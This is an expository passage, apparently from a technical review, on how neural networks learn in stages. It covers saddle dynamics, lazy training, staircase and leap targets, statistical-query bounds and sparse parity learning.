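In simulations, Zhang and colleagues confirmed predictions that follow from this difference. Giving all modes the same strength removed every plateau except the first in linear networks, but only shortened the plateaus in linear self-attention. Extra heads also shortened the plateaus in self-attention, because the largest starting values are closer together when there are more heads. Extra neurons made little difference to linear networks.

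The general results on saddles and manifolds apply to deep networks, but the analysis of growth rates covers only networks with two layers of weights and units that are linear or quadratic in their weights. Heuristic arguments and simulations support the rest of the cycle. Zhang and colleagues also identify two-layer tanh networks as a likely exception. These begin like linear networks, with all their neurons lining up in one direction, but this arrangement is not an invariant manifold for them, so nothing guides them to the next saddle. In the theory, a network adds units in order of growth rate, but this does not establish whether a given task has a next unit that helps. Staircase targets are tasks built to provide one at every stage.

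### The first escape in deep ReLU networks

In deep networks with ReLU neurons, the loss has kinks at the origin, so the saddle there can't be analyzed by its curvature in the usual way. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025) instead looked for escape directions, along which the weights grow without changing their proportions. They proved that in the fastest such direction, the weight matrices of later layers are close to rank one. The largest singular value in layer ℓ exceeds the others by a factor that grows at least like ℓ^¼. Much as in the product example, the escape time grows as the starting size shrinks, logarithmically in a two-layer network and as a power law in deeper ones.

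The early layers can have higher rank. Bantzis and colleagues studied a three-layer network on eight points spaced evenly around a circle, with targets alternating between +1 and −1. The fastest rank-one escape has a speed of 0.414, but they found one with a speed of 0.5 whose first layer has rank two. When they trained networks to maximize escape speed while holding the overall size of the weights fixed, wider networks were more likely to beat the rank-one speed. They suggest that with more neurons, some group of them is more likely to start out resembling a fast solution and outgrow the rest. But finding the fastest escape is computationally hard even in shallow networks, so in the worst case finding it this way could require an exponential number of neurons.

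They also trained a six-layer network on handwritten digits from small starting weights and saw two saddles. After the network escaped the first saddle, one singular value dominated every layer, most clearly in the later ones, and a second became prominent towards the end of training. This fits the idea that rank increases from stage to stage, but Bantzis and colleagues offer only conjectures about what happens after the first escape.

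### Why large starting weights remove the stages

The two-weight network has no plateau if it starts at a = 10 and b = 0, because b can grow quickly without a growing first. The initial output is 0, almost the same as with the small start, but the slope for b is now 10. The network fits its target when b reaches about 0.1, and by then a has grown only to 10.0005. Because a barely changes, the slope of the output with respect to b is almost constant, and the error decays exponentially from the beginning. It halves in about 0.007 units of time, whereas the small start needed 4.6 units for the product to reach one half. Training ends at one of the sharp solutions from the discussion of flat minima.

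*On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) describes lazy training, in which a network behaves throughout training like its linear approximation around the starting weights. The approximation is linear in the weights but not necessarily in the inputs. The network fits the data by combining features it had at the start. It may learn some combinations faster than others, but it doesn't build new features whose parts must grow together.

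Having many weights can produce the same effect even if none of them is very large, because tiny changes to each add up to a large change in the output. Jacot and colleagues analysed this for linear networks with hidden layers of width w, whose random starting weights have variance w^−γ. A wide network starts very near a global minimum of the loss and far from any saddle if γ is below 1 (the lazy regime), but near a saddle and far from any global minimum if γ is above 1. They found that the lazy regime has no bias towards low rank.

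Changing the starting scale is a better test of whether the training path matters than changing the depth, because the architecture and data can stay the same. In one of Chizat and colleagues' experiments, a two-layer ReLU network with 20 neurons learned from 15 examples labelled by a three-neuron network. It fitted the examples almost perfectly from both small and large starting weights. Its neurons lined up with those of the labelling network when the starting weights were small, but hardly moved when they were large. In a larger version with 100-dimensional inputs, test error rose with the starting scale until it matched that of the linear approximation.

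The possible endpoints were the same in both cases, but the starting point changed which one the network reached. A Bayesian could explain some of this by treating the distribution of starting weights as the prior, so that a larger scale means a different prior. This static account would include the scale, but it would also have to explain why the neurons stop so close to where they began.

Chizat and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 look more dramatic but are harder to interpret. Two widened image classifiers classified 89.7% and 91.0% of test images correctly with standard training, but only 61.7% and 56.7% in the lazy regime. The lazy networks also classified only 61.0% and 55.0% of their training images correctly. Because they didn't fit the training data, their results can't show which solution lazy training reaches when several would fit. The comparison still makes it unlikely that lazy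 training explains the success of ordinary image classifiers.

A network can learn in stages even when its starting weights are large. Zhang and colleagues started linear networks with large weights of low rank, close to an invariant manifold but far from any saddle. The loss dropped exponentially at first, then in steps. When the starting weights already had the rank that the task required, the loss fell exponentially throughout, but the network still ended with the low-rank solution associated with learning new features. A smooth drop in the loss is therefore not a reliable sign of lazy training.

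### Jumps beneath a smooth loss curve

Language models also usually have smooth loss curves, but they could still be learning in stages, because their loss is an average over very many pieces of text. If a hundred skills each account for 1% of the loss and are learned at different times, a sudden jump in one changes the total by only 1%. Some changes are large enough to stand out, though. Biderman and colleagues give the example of induction heads, attention heads that appear abruptly early in training and help a model continue patterns it has already seen in a text.

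Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for smaller jumps by splitting the loss by token (a word, part of a word or digit) and by direction in weight space. They chose directions along which the loss curved strongly at some point in training. For each token, they estimated how much the weights' movement along each direction had changed the loss, using the slope and a correction for curvature. They then grouped tokens whose loss curves changed at similar times, without specifying which skills to look for.

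They first tried this on a transformer with 9 million weights that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions quite well but did not isolate carrying a 1 from one column to the next. In the best group, only 51% of the tokens involved a carry. Splitting the loss by direction as well produced a group in which 97% did. After the total loss levelled off at about 1,000 steps, 35.5% of the groups from the new method had a breakthrough, compared with none of the groups from ordinary loss curves.

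The second result is weaker evidence of sudden learning than it sounds. Kangaslahti and colleagues dated a breakthrough to the point where a curve accelerates most, but even a gentle curve has such a point. They also discarded directions along which the average loss rose, and tokens whose own loss rose along a direction, so the remaining curves had to show improvement. The carrying result is more convincing because the researchers could check it against known labels. The method forms separate groups for each direction, which gives it more chances to find one good group, but its second direction alone gave a group with 90% carries.

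In a 40-million-weight model trained on English Wikipedia, 22 of the 26 retained directions had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. One group contained the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, the loss on noun phrases that rename the noun before them moved opposite to the loss on similar-looking phrases, such as items in a list. For several of these groups, the loss changed suddenly along one direction while the ordinary loss curve stayed smooth.

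*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) reported a related pattern in BERT, a model that learns to fill in missing words. When the researchers suppressed the attention patterns that track grammar, the model improved in jumps, first in using long stretches of context and then in using shorter ones. The loss on ordinary held-out text fell smoothly throughout.

All of these models are small by current standards. Kangaslahti and colleagues' method is hard to apply to large models because it needs frequent checkpoints and compute-intensive curvature calculations. A sequence of jumps also doesn't show that one skill was needed for the next, because a network would learn independent skills of different strengths one after another too, as a deep linear network does with its modes.

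## Which targets can be learned step by step?

Theorists train networks on artificial targets whose parts they choose, so that they can distinguish skills that build on one another from skills that just take different amounts of time to learn. The usual setting has d inputs x₁, x₂, …, x_d, each independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The target depends on only a few of the inputs, and the network has to learn which ones.

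Every function of such inputs is a sum of monomials, which are products of distinct inputs, each multiplied by a coefficient. For example, a majority vote among three inputs equals

½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)

and a parity is a single monomial. The correlation between two functions f and g means here the average of their product over all inputs, written E[fg]. Two different monomials always have correlation zero. Multiplying them cancels the inputs they share, since each input squared is 1, and leaves a product of at least one input, which is −1 as often as +1. The coefficient of a monomial is therefore its correlation with the target. In the majority vote, x₁ has a correlation of ½ with the outcome and x₁x₂ has none.

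### Staircases and leaps

*The staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, 2021) defined a class of targets in which every monomial with two or more inputs contains another of the target's monomials with exactly one input fewer. The simplest case with four inputs is x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄.

*The merged-staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2022) relaxed this condition to require only that the monomials can be ordered so that each adds at most one new input. The majority vote is a merged staircase because x₁, x₂ and x₃ introduce all the inputs before the triple product. It isn't a staircase in the stricter sense because it has no monomial with two inputs.

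Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, then measured how far a target is from having this property. If S₁, …, S_m are the sets of inputs in the target's monomials, the leap is

Leap(f) = min over orderings of max over i of |S_i \ (S₁ ∪ … ∪ S_{i−1})|

The bars count the inputs in the i-th monomial that no earlier one contained. The maximum is the largest number of new inputs that any monomial adds in a given order, and the leap is the smallest such maximum over all orders. Starting the four-step staircase with its longest monomial would introduce four inputs at once, but going from x₁ up to the longest monomial introduces them one at a time, so the leap is 1. Choosing the monomial with the fewest unseen inputs at each step always gives an order that achieves the minimum.

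| Target | New inputs at each stage of the easiest order | Leap |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 |
| x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ | 1, 2 | 2 |
| x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 2, 2 | 2 |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 4 | 4 |
| x₁ + x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇ | 1, 6 | 6 |

### How one input makes the next visible

Consider a neuron that outputs aσ(w·x), where w·x = w₁x₁ + … + w_dx_d and σ is a fixed nonlinear function. The loss is half the squared error. While the network's output is still close to zero, the downhill slope for the weight w_i is

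a·E[f·σ′(w·x)·x_i]

where f is the target and σ′ is the derivative of σ. If every w_i is zero, σ′ is a constant and the slope is proportional to E[f·x_i]. For the four-step staircase this correlation is 1 for x₁ and 0 for every other input, so only w₁ starts to grow.

As w₁ grows, σ′ begins to vary with x₁. Since x₁ is always +1 or −1, σ′(w₁x₁) equals A + Bx₁ exactly, where A is the average of σ′(w₁) and σ′(−w₁), and B is half the difference between them. The slope for w₂ becomes

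a(A·E[f·x₂] + B·E[f·x₁x₂]) = a(A·0 + B·1) = aB

If σ(u) = ¼(1 + u)⁴ and w₁ = 0.1, then σ′(w₁) is 1.331, σ′(−w₁) is 0.729 and B is 0.301. The slope for w₂, which was zero before w₁ grew, is now 0.301a. The slope for w₃ is still zero because the target contains neither x₃ nor x₁x₃. Once w₂ grows too, σ′ gains an x₁x₂ term, and the monomial x₁x₂x₃ then gives w₃ a slope. Meanwhile, fitting x₁ removes only x₁ from the remaining error, so the longer monomials still contribute to the slopes.

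The calculation works only if σ′ differs at w₁ and −w₁. In a linear neuron, or a tanh neuron without a constant input, the two values are equal, so B is zero and x₂ goes undetected. This is why the theorem Abbe and colleagues proved in 2022 for plain staircases requires the relevant derivatives of σ at zero to be nonzero. In their simulations, they used a sigmoid (an S-shaped function) shifted to one side.

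Now suppose that x₁x₂x₃x₄ is the whole target. With all the weights at zero, the slope for w₁ is proportional to E[x₂x₃x₄], which is zero, and the slopes for the other three relevant weights are zero for the same reason. Starting w₁ at 0.1 wouldn't help, because the slope for w₂ would then be a(A·E[x₁x₃x₄] + B·E[x₃x₄]), and both averages are zero. A relevant weight has a nonzero slope only when the other three are all nonzero.

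In practice, weights start at small random values, typically around 1/√d. The slope for w₁ is then roughly proportional to w₂w₃w₄, which is about d^(−3/2) in size. With 100 inputs that is 0.001, compared with 1 for x₁ in the staircase. Up to constant factors, the four weights grow by the same law as the factors in the loss ½(1 − a₁a₂a₃a₄)², where growth from 0.1 to 0.5 takes 48 units of time.

### How long the search takes

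The figure of 48 units applies to training with an exact gradient. Online SGD, which uses a new example at each step, takes much longer because its gradient estimates are noisy. For a monomial of k inputs and a learning rate η, the slope moves a relevant weight by about ηT·d^(−(k−1)/2) in T steps. Individual examples also push each weight by about η per step in random directions, which adds up to about η√T. For the weight to double, the drift has to reach the weight's starting size, d^(−1/2), while the noise stays below it. Both conditions hold only if η is at most about d^(−k/2), and then T is at least about d^(k−1). With k = 4 and d = 100, the learning rate has to be about 0.0001 and the search takes about a million steps. For k of 3 or more, later doublings are much quicker, because the slope rises with the weights.

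Abbe and colleagues conjectured in 2023 that the leap sets the cost for sums of monomials in the same way. Ignoring logarithms and a factor that depends on the accuracy required, online SGD would need about d^max(leap−1, 1) steps. Each step takes about d operations per neuron, so the total time is about

d^max(leap, 2)

With 100 inputs, and ignoring constant factors, the four-step staircase should take about 100 steps and 10⁴ operations, while x₁x₂x₃x₄ alone should take about 10⁶ steps and 10⁸ operations. The conjecture covers fully connected networks whose starting weights are drawn at random with no preferred direction, and it may fail for a negligible set of coefficients. It assumes that the number of relevant inputs stays fixed as d grows.

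The best-established case is leap 1. In 2022, Abbe and colleagues proved that a two-layer network trained in one pass, at a particular scaling of its weights and learning rate, can learn a fixed target from a number of examples proportional to d only if the target is a merged staircase. In the proof, the starting weights on the relevant inputs shrink to zero as d goes to infinity, so learning the target requires gradient flow to reach zero loss with those weights starting at exactly zero. For x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ it can't, because w₂ has a nonzero gradient only if w₃ is nonzero, and vice versa, so both stay at zero.

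Nearly all merged staircases are learnable in this sense. One exception is x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₄, which stays the same when x₁ is swapped with x₂ and x₃ with x₄. In the limit, each neuron's weights therefore keep w₁ equal to w₂ and w₃ equal to w₄, so the network can't include x₁x₃ without including x₂x₃ just as strongly. Almost any change to the coefficients removes this symmetry. The general theorem requires σ to be a polynomial of degree 2^(8P) for P relevant inputs, or about four billion for four inputs. Abbe and colleagues extend the argument to smoother and more familiar functions with a technical caveat, and plain staircases require much weaker conditions on σ. In a simulation with 100 inputs and 100 neurons, the four-step staircase followed the limiting theory closely, and the network learned its monomials in order of degree.

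The theorem sharply separates leap 1 from leap 2, but the conjecture implies that their training times differ by no more than logarithmic factors. Two weights that have to grow together do so exponentially, as in the two-weight network, so their plateau lengthens only with the logarithm of d. Beyond leap 2, each additional input in a leap multiplies the training time by d.

For larger leaps, the 2023 paper has proofs only for inputs drawn from a Gaussian distribution. In that setting, certain polynomials replace powers, and an input that appears only through a high-degree polynomial counts several times toward the leap. For example, z³ − 3z uses just one input but has leap 3, because it has no correlation with z or with any quadratic function of z. Abbe and colleagues proved that a two-layer network finds the relevant inputs in about d^(leap−1) steps when each monomial contains the one before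 it and adds at least two to the count. They proved that the network then fits the whole target for a narrower family, made up of nested sums of plain products and single polynomials of one input. The proofs use a modified SGD that trains one layer at a time and limits the size of the weights. For +1/−1 inputs and a leap above 1, the conjecture is supported by experiments and by lower bounds for an idealised learner.

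Both targets in the d = 100 example are easy to identify with unlimited computing time. There are 3,921,225 ways to choose four inputs out of 100. A wrong choice agrees with a random example's label half the time, so after 30 examples about 0.004 wrong choices would remain on average. There are 24 times as many four-step staircases, because the order of the inputs matters, yet SGD learns the staircase faster. This comparison between two tasks shows that the route to a target governs how long learning takes, but it doesn't show which of two solutions to the same task a network would find.

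The network has this advantage only if it changes its features. Abbe and colleagues proved that any method that only combines fixed features needs at least on the order of d^D examples to learn a target of degree D, regardless of which simpler monomials the target contains. A network in the lazy regime only combines fixed features, so it would need on the order of d⁴ examples for both the staircase and the single product.

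### Training networks on staircases

In their 2021 experiment, Abbe and colleagues used 30 inputs and a residual network with five layers of 40 ReLU neurons, in which each layer adds its output to its input. They trained it with ordinary SGD on the ten-step staircase and, separately, on only the product of the same ten inputs, with identical settings. On the staircase, the error fell almost to zero as the network learned the monomials in order of degree, up to the product of all ten inputs. The network made no progress when trained on that product alone. Its size can't explain the failure, since the same network could represent the product as part of the staircase.

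Their accompanying theorem applies to a much less ordinary network, which has sparse random connections and neurons that square their inputs, and which trains neuron by neuron, layer by layer. Earlier results had shown that SGD can learn staircases in polynomial time (no more than some fixed power of the problem's size), but only in networks built so that different parts emulate the steps of another learning algorithm. The 2021 theorem needs no such design, because the network's random connections follow the same rule throughout each layer.

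In 2023, Abbe and colleagues gave a two-layer network with 300 neurons a target with uneven steps:

x₁ + x₁x₂⋯x₅ + x₁x₂⋯x₉ + x₁x₂⋯x₁₄

The stages bring in 1, 4, 4 and 5 new inputs. With d = 100, the network learned x₁ in roughly d steps, the next two monomials in about d³ steps each, and the last in about d⁴, with a plateau before each drop in the loss. These figures match the conjecture, but an order-of-magnitude match at one value of d can't establish the exponent. Both layers trained together at a constant learning rate, without the changes to SGD that the proofs require. In a five-layer residual network learning x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂⋯x₆, the plateaus became more prominent as d rose from 50 to 400. Abbe and colleagues saw the relevant inputs appear in groups in the first-layer weights of a similar network trained on a leap-4 target.

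A network can find the relevant inputs and still struggle to fit the target. On Gaussian data with 50 inputs, a two-layer network quickly found the three inputs in x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ but struggled to combine them. A five-layer network did better, though Abbe and colleagues leave open why. Combining the inputs gets harder as the number of relevant inputs grows. The target x₁ + … + x₅₀ + x₁x₂⋯x₅₀ has leap 1, because the single terms reveal all fifty inputs, but the network must then compute a parity of fifty inputs. Abbe and colleagues use a similar example to explain why the conjecture assumes a fixed number of relevant inputs. The leap measures how hard it is to find the inputs, so it can badly underestimate the total difficulty of learning when many inputs matter.

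### Learning from correlations alone

The lower bounds concern a learner that receives only averages over the data, not individual examples. In each correlational statistical query (CSQ), it chooses a function φ with values between −1 and 1 and receives the average of φ(x)·y, where y is the label, with an error of up to some tolerance τ. *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent* (2022) connects these queries to training. For the squared error, the part of the gradient that involves the labels is an average of y times a function of x, so it is a CSQ. The gradient on a batch of b examples has an error of about 1/√b, so a larger batch corresponds to a smaller tolerance.

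A learner can find the four-step staircase with 100 + 99 + 98 + 97 = 394 queries. It asks for the correlation of the label with each of the 100 single inputs, then with x₁ times each of the other 99, and so on. For x₁x₂x₃x₄ alone, it could try all 3,921,225 products of four inputs. One query can test many products at once, but the squared correlations between φ and all the monomials add up to at most 1, so at most 1/τ² monomials can have a correlation above τ with φ. With τ = 0.1, a reply of zero rules out at most 100 candidates, so the learner may need about 39,000 queries. More generally, Abbe and colleagues proved that the query complexity grows at least like d^leap for +1/−1 inputs. For Gaussian inputs they proved only d^(leap/2), though they expect the d^leap bound to hold there too.

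These bounds don't apply directly to SGD. The errors in the replies to a CSQ learner's queries have a different structure from the noise of random examples, so *Learning sum of diverse features* (2024) treats CSQ bounds as a baseline for SGD. Conversely, a target that is easy for a CSQ learner may be hard for SGD. Only one function is the product of all d inputs, so a CSQ learner that knows the target is this product needs no queries, but an ordinary network with Gaussian starting weights may never learn it.

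CSQ learning also has an exact counterpart in a theory of biological evolution. *Evolvability* (Valiant, 2009) models an organism as a function r that responds to each circumstance x with +1 or −1. An ideal function f gives the best response, and the organism's fitness is E[r·f]. In each generation, mutation produces a limited number of variants, and selection keeps one that is noticeably fitter or, if there is none, one that is about equally fit. A class of ideal functions is evolvable if this process gets close to any member of the class using polynomially many variants and generations. Valiant showed that a logical AND of some of the inputs is evolvable when the inputs are uniformly random, and that parity is not. The AND of three inputs, written as 1 if all are +1 and 0 otherwise, equals (1 + x₁)(1 + x₂)(1 + x₃)/8, which contains every monomial of the three inputs and so has leap 1.

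Vitaly Feldman proved in 2008 that a class is evolvable exactly when a CSQ learner can learn it efficiently, a result that *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020) surveys. A CSQ learner can simulate evolution because selection depends only on fitness, which is a correlation with the target. Evolution can also simulate a CSQ learner that queries a function φ. A mutation adds a small amount of φ to the organism's current function, and whether selection favours the mutation depends on whether φ correlates with the target. *Evolution with Drifting Targets* (2010) extends the equivalence to targets that change slowly.

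A later theorem comes even closer to the idea of a useful step. Suppose that inputs follow a fixed distribution and that ψ is the learner's current approximation to f. Feldman (2010), in *A Complete Characterization of Statistical Query Learning with Applications to Evolvability*, showed that a class is learnable from statistical queries exactly when every unfinished ψ has a small menu of functions, at least one of which has a noticeable correlation with the remaining error f − ψ. If g is on the menu, has values between −1 and 1, and E[g(f − ψ)] is at least γ, then adding γg to ψ gives

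E[(f − ψ − γg)²] ≤ E[(f − ψ)²] − 2γ² + γ² = E[(f − ψ)²] − γ²

Every such step lowers the squared error by at least γ². For a +1/−1 target, the error is 1 at ψ = 0, so at most 1/γ² steps are possible. (Feldman also clips the function to stay between −1 and 1, which never increases the error.) In this setting, then, a class is learnable if and only if a useful step is always available.

But the menu can be designed for the class. For products of four inputs, it could list every such product, and the search would end in one step after comparing millions of options. A network has no such list. Its weights determine which small changes it can make, and these usually start with single inputs because a neuron first adds up its inputs. In 2021, Abbe and colleagues proposed a target that would separate the two kinds of learner. It is a staircase that runs up to the product of all d inputs but is missing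 its lower steps. A learner that can make any statistical query can start at the top, where the monomial is known, and work down. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that gradient descent on an ordinary network can't learn such targets if enough steps are missing.

### Correlated inputs, repeated examples and transformed labels

The leap assumes independent inputs, but real inputs are rarely independent, and correlations between them can supply a step that the target lacks. If x₃ and x₄ agree three times out of four, then E[x₃x₄] is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. The product x₁x₂x₃x₄ then has a correlation of 0.5 with x₁x₂, so a learner can find that pair before it has learned anything about the other two inputs.

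Bardone and Goldt (2024), in *Sliding Down the Stairs*, proved an effect of this kind for a single neuron. The neuron must distinguish pure Gaussian noise from points that carry two hidden signals. One signal stretches the points along a direction u and appears in the correlations between pairs of inputs. The other acts along a direction v and appears only in higher-order statistics. When each example is used once, finding u alone takes about d·log²d examples, and finding v alone takes about d³. If the two signals vary independently, the neuron still can't find v with many fewer than d³ examples, at least at low learning rates. If they are positively correlated, d·log²d examples are enough to find both.

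Let α_u and α_v be the neuron's overlaps with the two directions. Early in training, α_v grows at a rate of roughly

c·α_u + c′·α_v³

where c is zero if the signals are independent. If both overlaps are 0.1, α_v³ is only 0.001, so even a modest value of c makes v much easier to find. In simulations with 128 inputs and a two-layer network of 512 neurons, the network began to use the higher-order signal after about 10⁴ steps when the signals were correlated, compared with about 10⁶ when they weren't. Making the directions u and v overlap did not speed up learning. Bardone and Goldt also note that networks trained on CIFAR-10 move quickly from pairwise to higher-order statistics without a plateau, as in their correlated model. That suggests natural images contain steps of this kind, though a similar loss curve could have other causes.

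Repeating examples can also reduce the number needed. Online SGD needs about d^(leap−1) examples because every step uses a new one. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that several passes over the same data would reduce this to about d^max(leap/2, 1). For a target of leap 4 with d = 100 inputs, that is 10⁴ examples instead of 10⁶. *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (2024) shows that using a batch just twice is enough for gradient descent to overcome the limits set by the leap on many targets. This can even work better than a single pass over more examples. Some targets remain hard, including functions with symmetries that the network takes a long time to break.

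The explanation is that reusing an example changes how the update depends on its label. A first step on the example (x, y) moves the neuron's weights by an amount proportional to y·x. If η‖x‖² is around 1, this shifts w·x on that example by a non-negligible amount c·y. The slope in the second step therefore contains y·σ′(w·x + c·y), which is no longer proportional to y. As *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (2024) explains, the network has in effect transformed the label, although the loss function is unchanged. A CSQ learner can't do this, because its queries only multiply y by a function of x.

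For the target y = z³ − 3z, for example, squaring the label lowers the leap from 3 to 2 and the number of steps from about d² to about d, ignoring logarithmic factors. This is because y has no correlation with z² − 1, but y² does: the average of y²(z² − 1) is 36. Transforming the label does not help with parity. A parity label is always +1 or −1, so any transformation of it has the form α + βy, and its correlations carry no more information about the target than those of y.

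## What happens when no intermediate step is useful?

Finding only some of the inputs that determine a parity doesn't improve predictions, but a small network can compute the parity exactly. If the target is the product of four ±1 inputs hidden among n, it depends only on the sum of those four. That sum can be −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4, and the product alternates between +1 and −1 along those values. A few ReLU neurons can reproduce this zigzag.

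Linear algebra also finds the rule easily if the examples contain no errors. Writing each +1 as 0 and each −1 as 1 turns the product into a sum, and only whether that sum is odd or even matters. Each example then gives a linear equation with one unknown per input. The unknown is 1 if the input belongs to the hidden subset and 0 if it doesn't. For n inputs, roughly n examples determine all the unknowns, and Gaussian elimination solves the equations in about n³ operations, or 125,000 for 50 inputs. SGD instead follows averages over examples, and for parity those averages depend very little on which subset is the right one.

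### Why the gradient barely depends on the target

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, measured how much the gradient changes when the target changes. Fix the weights of any network, let p be its output and h the target, and let g_j be the rate at which the output changes with weight w_j. For half the squared error, the slope of the loss in w_j is

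E[(p − h)·g_j]

Only the part E[h·g_j] depends on the target. Different parities have zero correlation with one another, so the squares of E[h·g_j], added up over all the candidate parities, come to at most E[g_j²]. If there are |H| candidates, the average square is at most E[g_j²]/|H|. Adding up the weights gives

Var ≤ G²/|H|

where G² is the expected squared length of the output's gradient. Var is the mean squared distance between the loss gradient for a randomly chosen target and the average gradient over all targets.

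Fifty inputs have 19,600 subsets of size 3, so the gradient typically differs from the average by at most G/140. There are 15,890,700 subsets of size 6, which lowers that limit to about G/3,986. A batch of b examples estimates the gradient with an error of around G/√b, so for size 6 the error falls to the size of this difference only when b reaches about 16 million.

The bound holds for every architecture, but it is an average over targets at weights chosen without knowledge of the target. The slope can be steep close to weights that already compute the right parity, but any given weights can be close to the solution for only a few of the candidates. A designer who knows the subset in advance can avoid the difficulty by building a suitable network for it.

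To test the idea, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose a random subset of the d inputs and trained a ReLU network with 10d neurons, several times more than the rule requires. At around d = 30, where there are over a billion possible subsets, training no longer beat chance in a reasonable time.

### Learning sparse parities

A random subset of 30 inputs usually has about 15 members. Only 27,405 subsets have exactly 4, and SGD can find one of those. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks on parities of two, three or four inputs out of 10, 20 or 30, with fresh examples at every step. Their 15 main configurations included two-layer networks of 10 to 1,000 neurons, single neurons with a wave-shaped response, and networks that multiply several linear functions. They combined these with batches of 1 to 1,024 examples, three loss functions and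 three kinds of random starting weights. For every combination, at least 5 of 25 runs reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps at one or more of the four learning rates tested. Small transformers, and networks barely wide enough to express the parity, needed batches of at least 16.

On these small problems, the number of steps grew roughly as a power of n, with an exponent proportional to k. This is close to the n^k steps needed to try every subset. The exponent increased for larger n, so the power law doesn't continue indefinitely under standard training.

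In nearly all the configurations, the error stayed near chance for most of the run and then fell quickly. Barak and colleagues found good evidence that this drop was not a lucky find at the end of a blind search. A search that guesses subsets at random finishes in under 1% of its average time in about 1% of runs, so a million runs should include about 10,000 very early finishes. In a million training runs, they saw no successes near the start. When they repeated training from the same starting weights with different examples, the finishing times were similar. The networks weren't doing Gaussian elimination either, because they still learned a parity of three inputs out of 50 when about 49% of the labels were flipped, given enough steps.

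During the plateau, the weights drift slowly. For example, a ReLU neuron might have 51 inputs, each +1 or −1, with all its weights at 1 and a target y that is the parity, or product, of four of the inputs. If the loss only rewards agreement with the label, its slope for weight w_i is, apart from sign, the average of y·x_i, counting examples on which the neuron is inactive as zero. This y·x_i is a product of three inputs if x_i is one of the four relevant inputs, and a product of five if it is not. The neuron is active when most inputs are +1, so its activity is a majority vote, which correlates weakly with a product of three inputs and much more weakly with a product of five. The slopes are about 0.0011 for each relevant weight and 0.00007 for each irrelevant one.

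Barak and colleagues call this difference a Fourier gap. It shrinks like n^(−(k−1)/2), so detecting it takes around n^(k−1) examples, or close to a million here. They proved that a two-layer ReLU network with special starting weights and batches of about n^k examples learns the parity of any k inputs when k is even. At that batch size, a single step is enough to distinguish the right inputs from the rest. Training with small batches appears to accumulate the same signal gradually, but their proof for that case covers only a simplified network.

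That simplified network also shows why the error stays flat. It multiplies k linear functions, each with its own block of inputs, and each block contains one relevant input. If all the weights start at 1 and follow the exact gradient, each relevant weight v obeys

dv/dt = v^(k−1)

while the others stay put. This is the growth law of the earlier product example, without the slowdown near the target. Each linear function adds its relevant input to many irrelevant ones, so the sign of the output is nearly random until v is comparable to the square root of the block size. With four blocks of 100 inputs, v has to reach about 5 before the error drops below 49%, and by then 96% of the training time has passed.

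Barak and colleagues saw the same drift in ordinary training. The largest distance that any weight had moved from its starting value rose throughout the plateau, and they could clearly distinguish this rise from training on noise. The loss began to fall once the relevant weights had outgrown all the irrelevant ones. In two-layer networks with 1,000 polynomial neurons, however, the error fell from the beginning.

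### Does hidden progress refute the kinetic account?

SGD learns sparse parities even though knowing only some of the relevant inputs doesn't help predict the label. This doesn't refute the kinetic account, because a step is useful if it lowers the expected loss, even by too little to see on the loss curve. In the simplified network, as in the earlier product example, the loss falls this way throughout the plateau.

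This defence is weak unless it is quantitative. If any slope counts, however faint, the account excludes almost nothing, since some slope led to nearly every solution SGD has reached. The account becomes testable when the size of the slope predicts the training time. For parity, the gap predicts that each additional relevant input multiplies the number of examples needed by about n, and the small experiments roughly agree. The matching lower bound is the leap conjecture applied to a single product. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) notes proofs of it under specific assumptions, such as noisy gradients averaged over all possible inputs.

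The rise in weight movement is weaker evidence than the gap. Barak and colleagues point out that a program that tests subsets in alphabetical order also has a hidden measure of progress, its position in the list. Weight movement shows that training isn't a search without memory, but the analysis of the gradient is needed to show that the network builds the solution gradually.

Another experiment by Barak and colleagues shows that a useful step needn't add a complete component. It can consist of slight changes in several layers at once, none of which would help without the others. A three-layer network of squaring neurons can compute a parity of four inputs as a product of two pairs. Training the first layer alone can't work, because a single squaring layer has no correlation with a product of four inputs and its gradient is exactly zero. But when they trained all the layers together, all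 ten runs succeeded within 20,000 steps, with up to 30 inputs.

These experiments measure how long learning takes, not which of several solutions the network learns, because only the parity itself fits when every training step uses fresh examples.

### Width as extra starting points

Barak and colleagues measured how training time depends on width for parities of three inputs out of 30, 40 and 50, using networks from a single neuron to three million neurons wide. Training time levelled off as width grew. If each neuron had searched independently, a network with a thousand times as many neurons would have found the three relevant inputs about a thousand times sooner. The main benefit of great width was that fewer runs were exceptionally slow.

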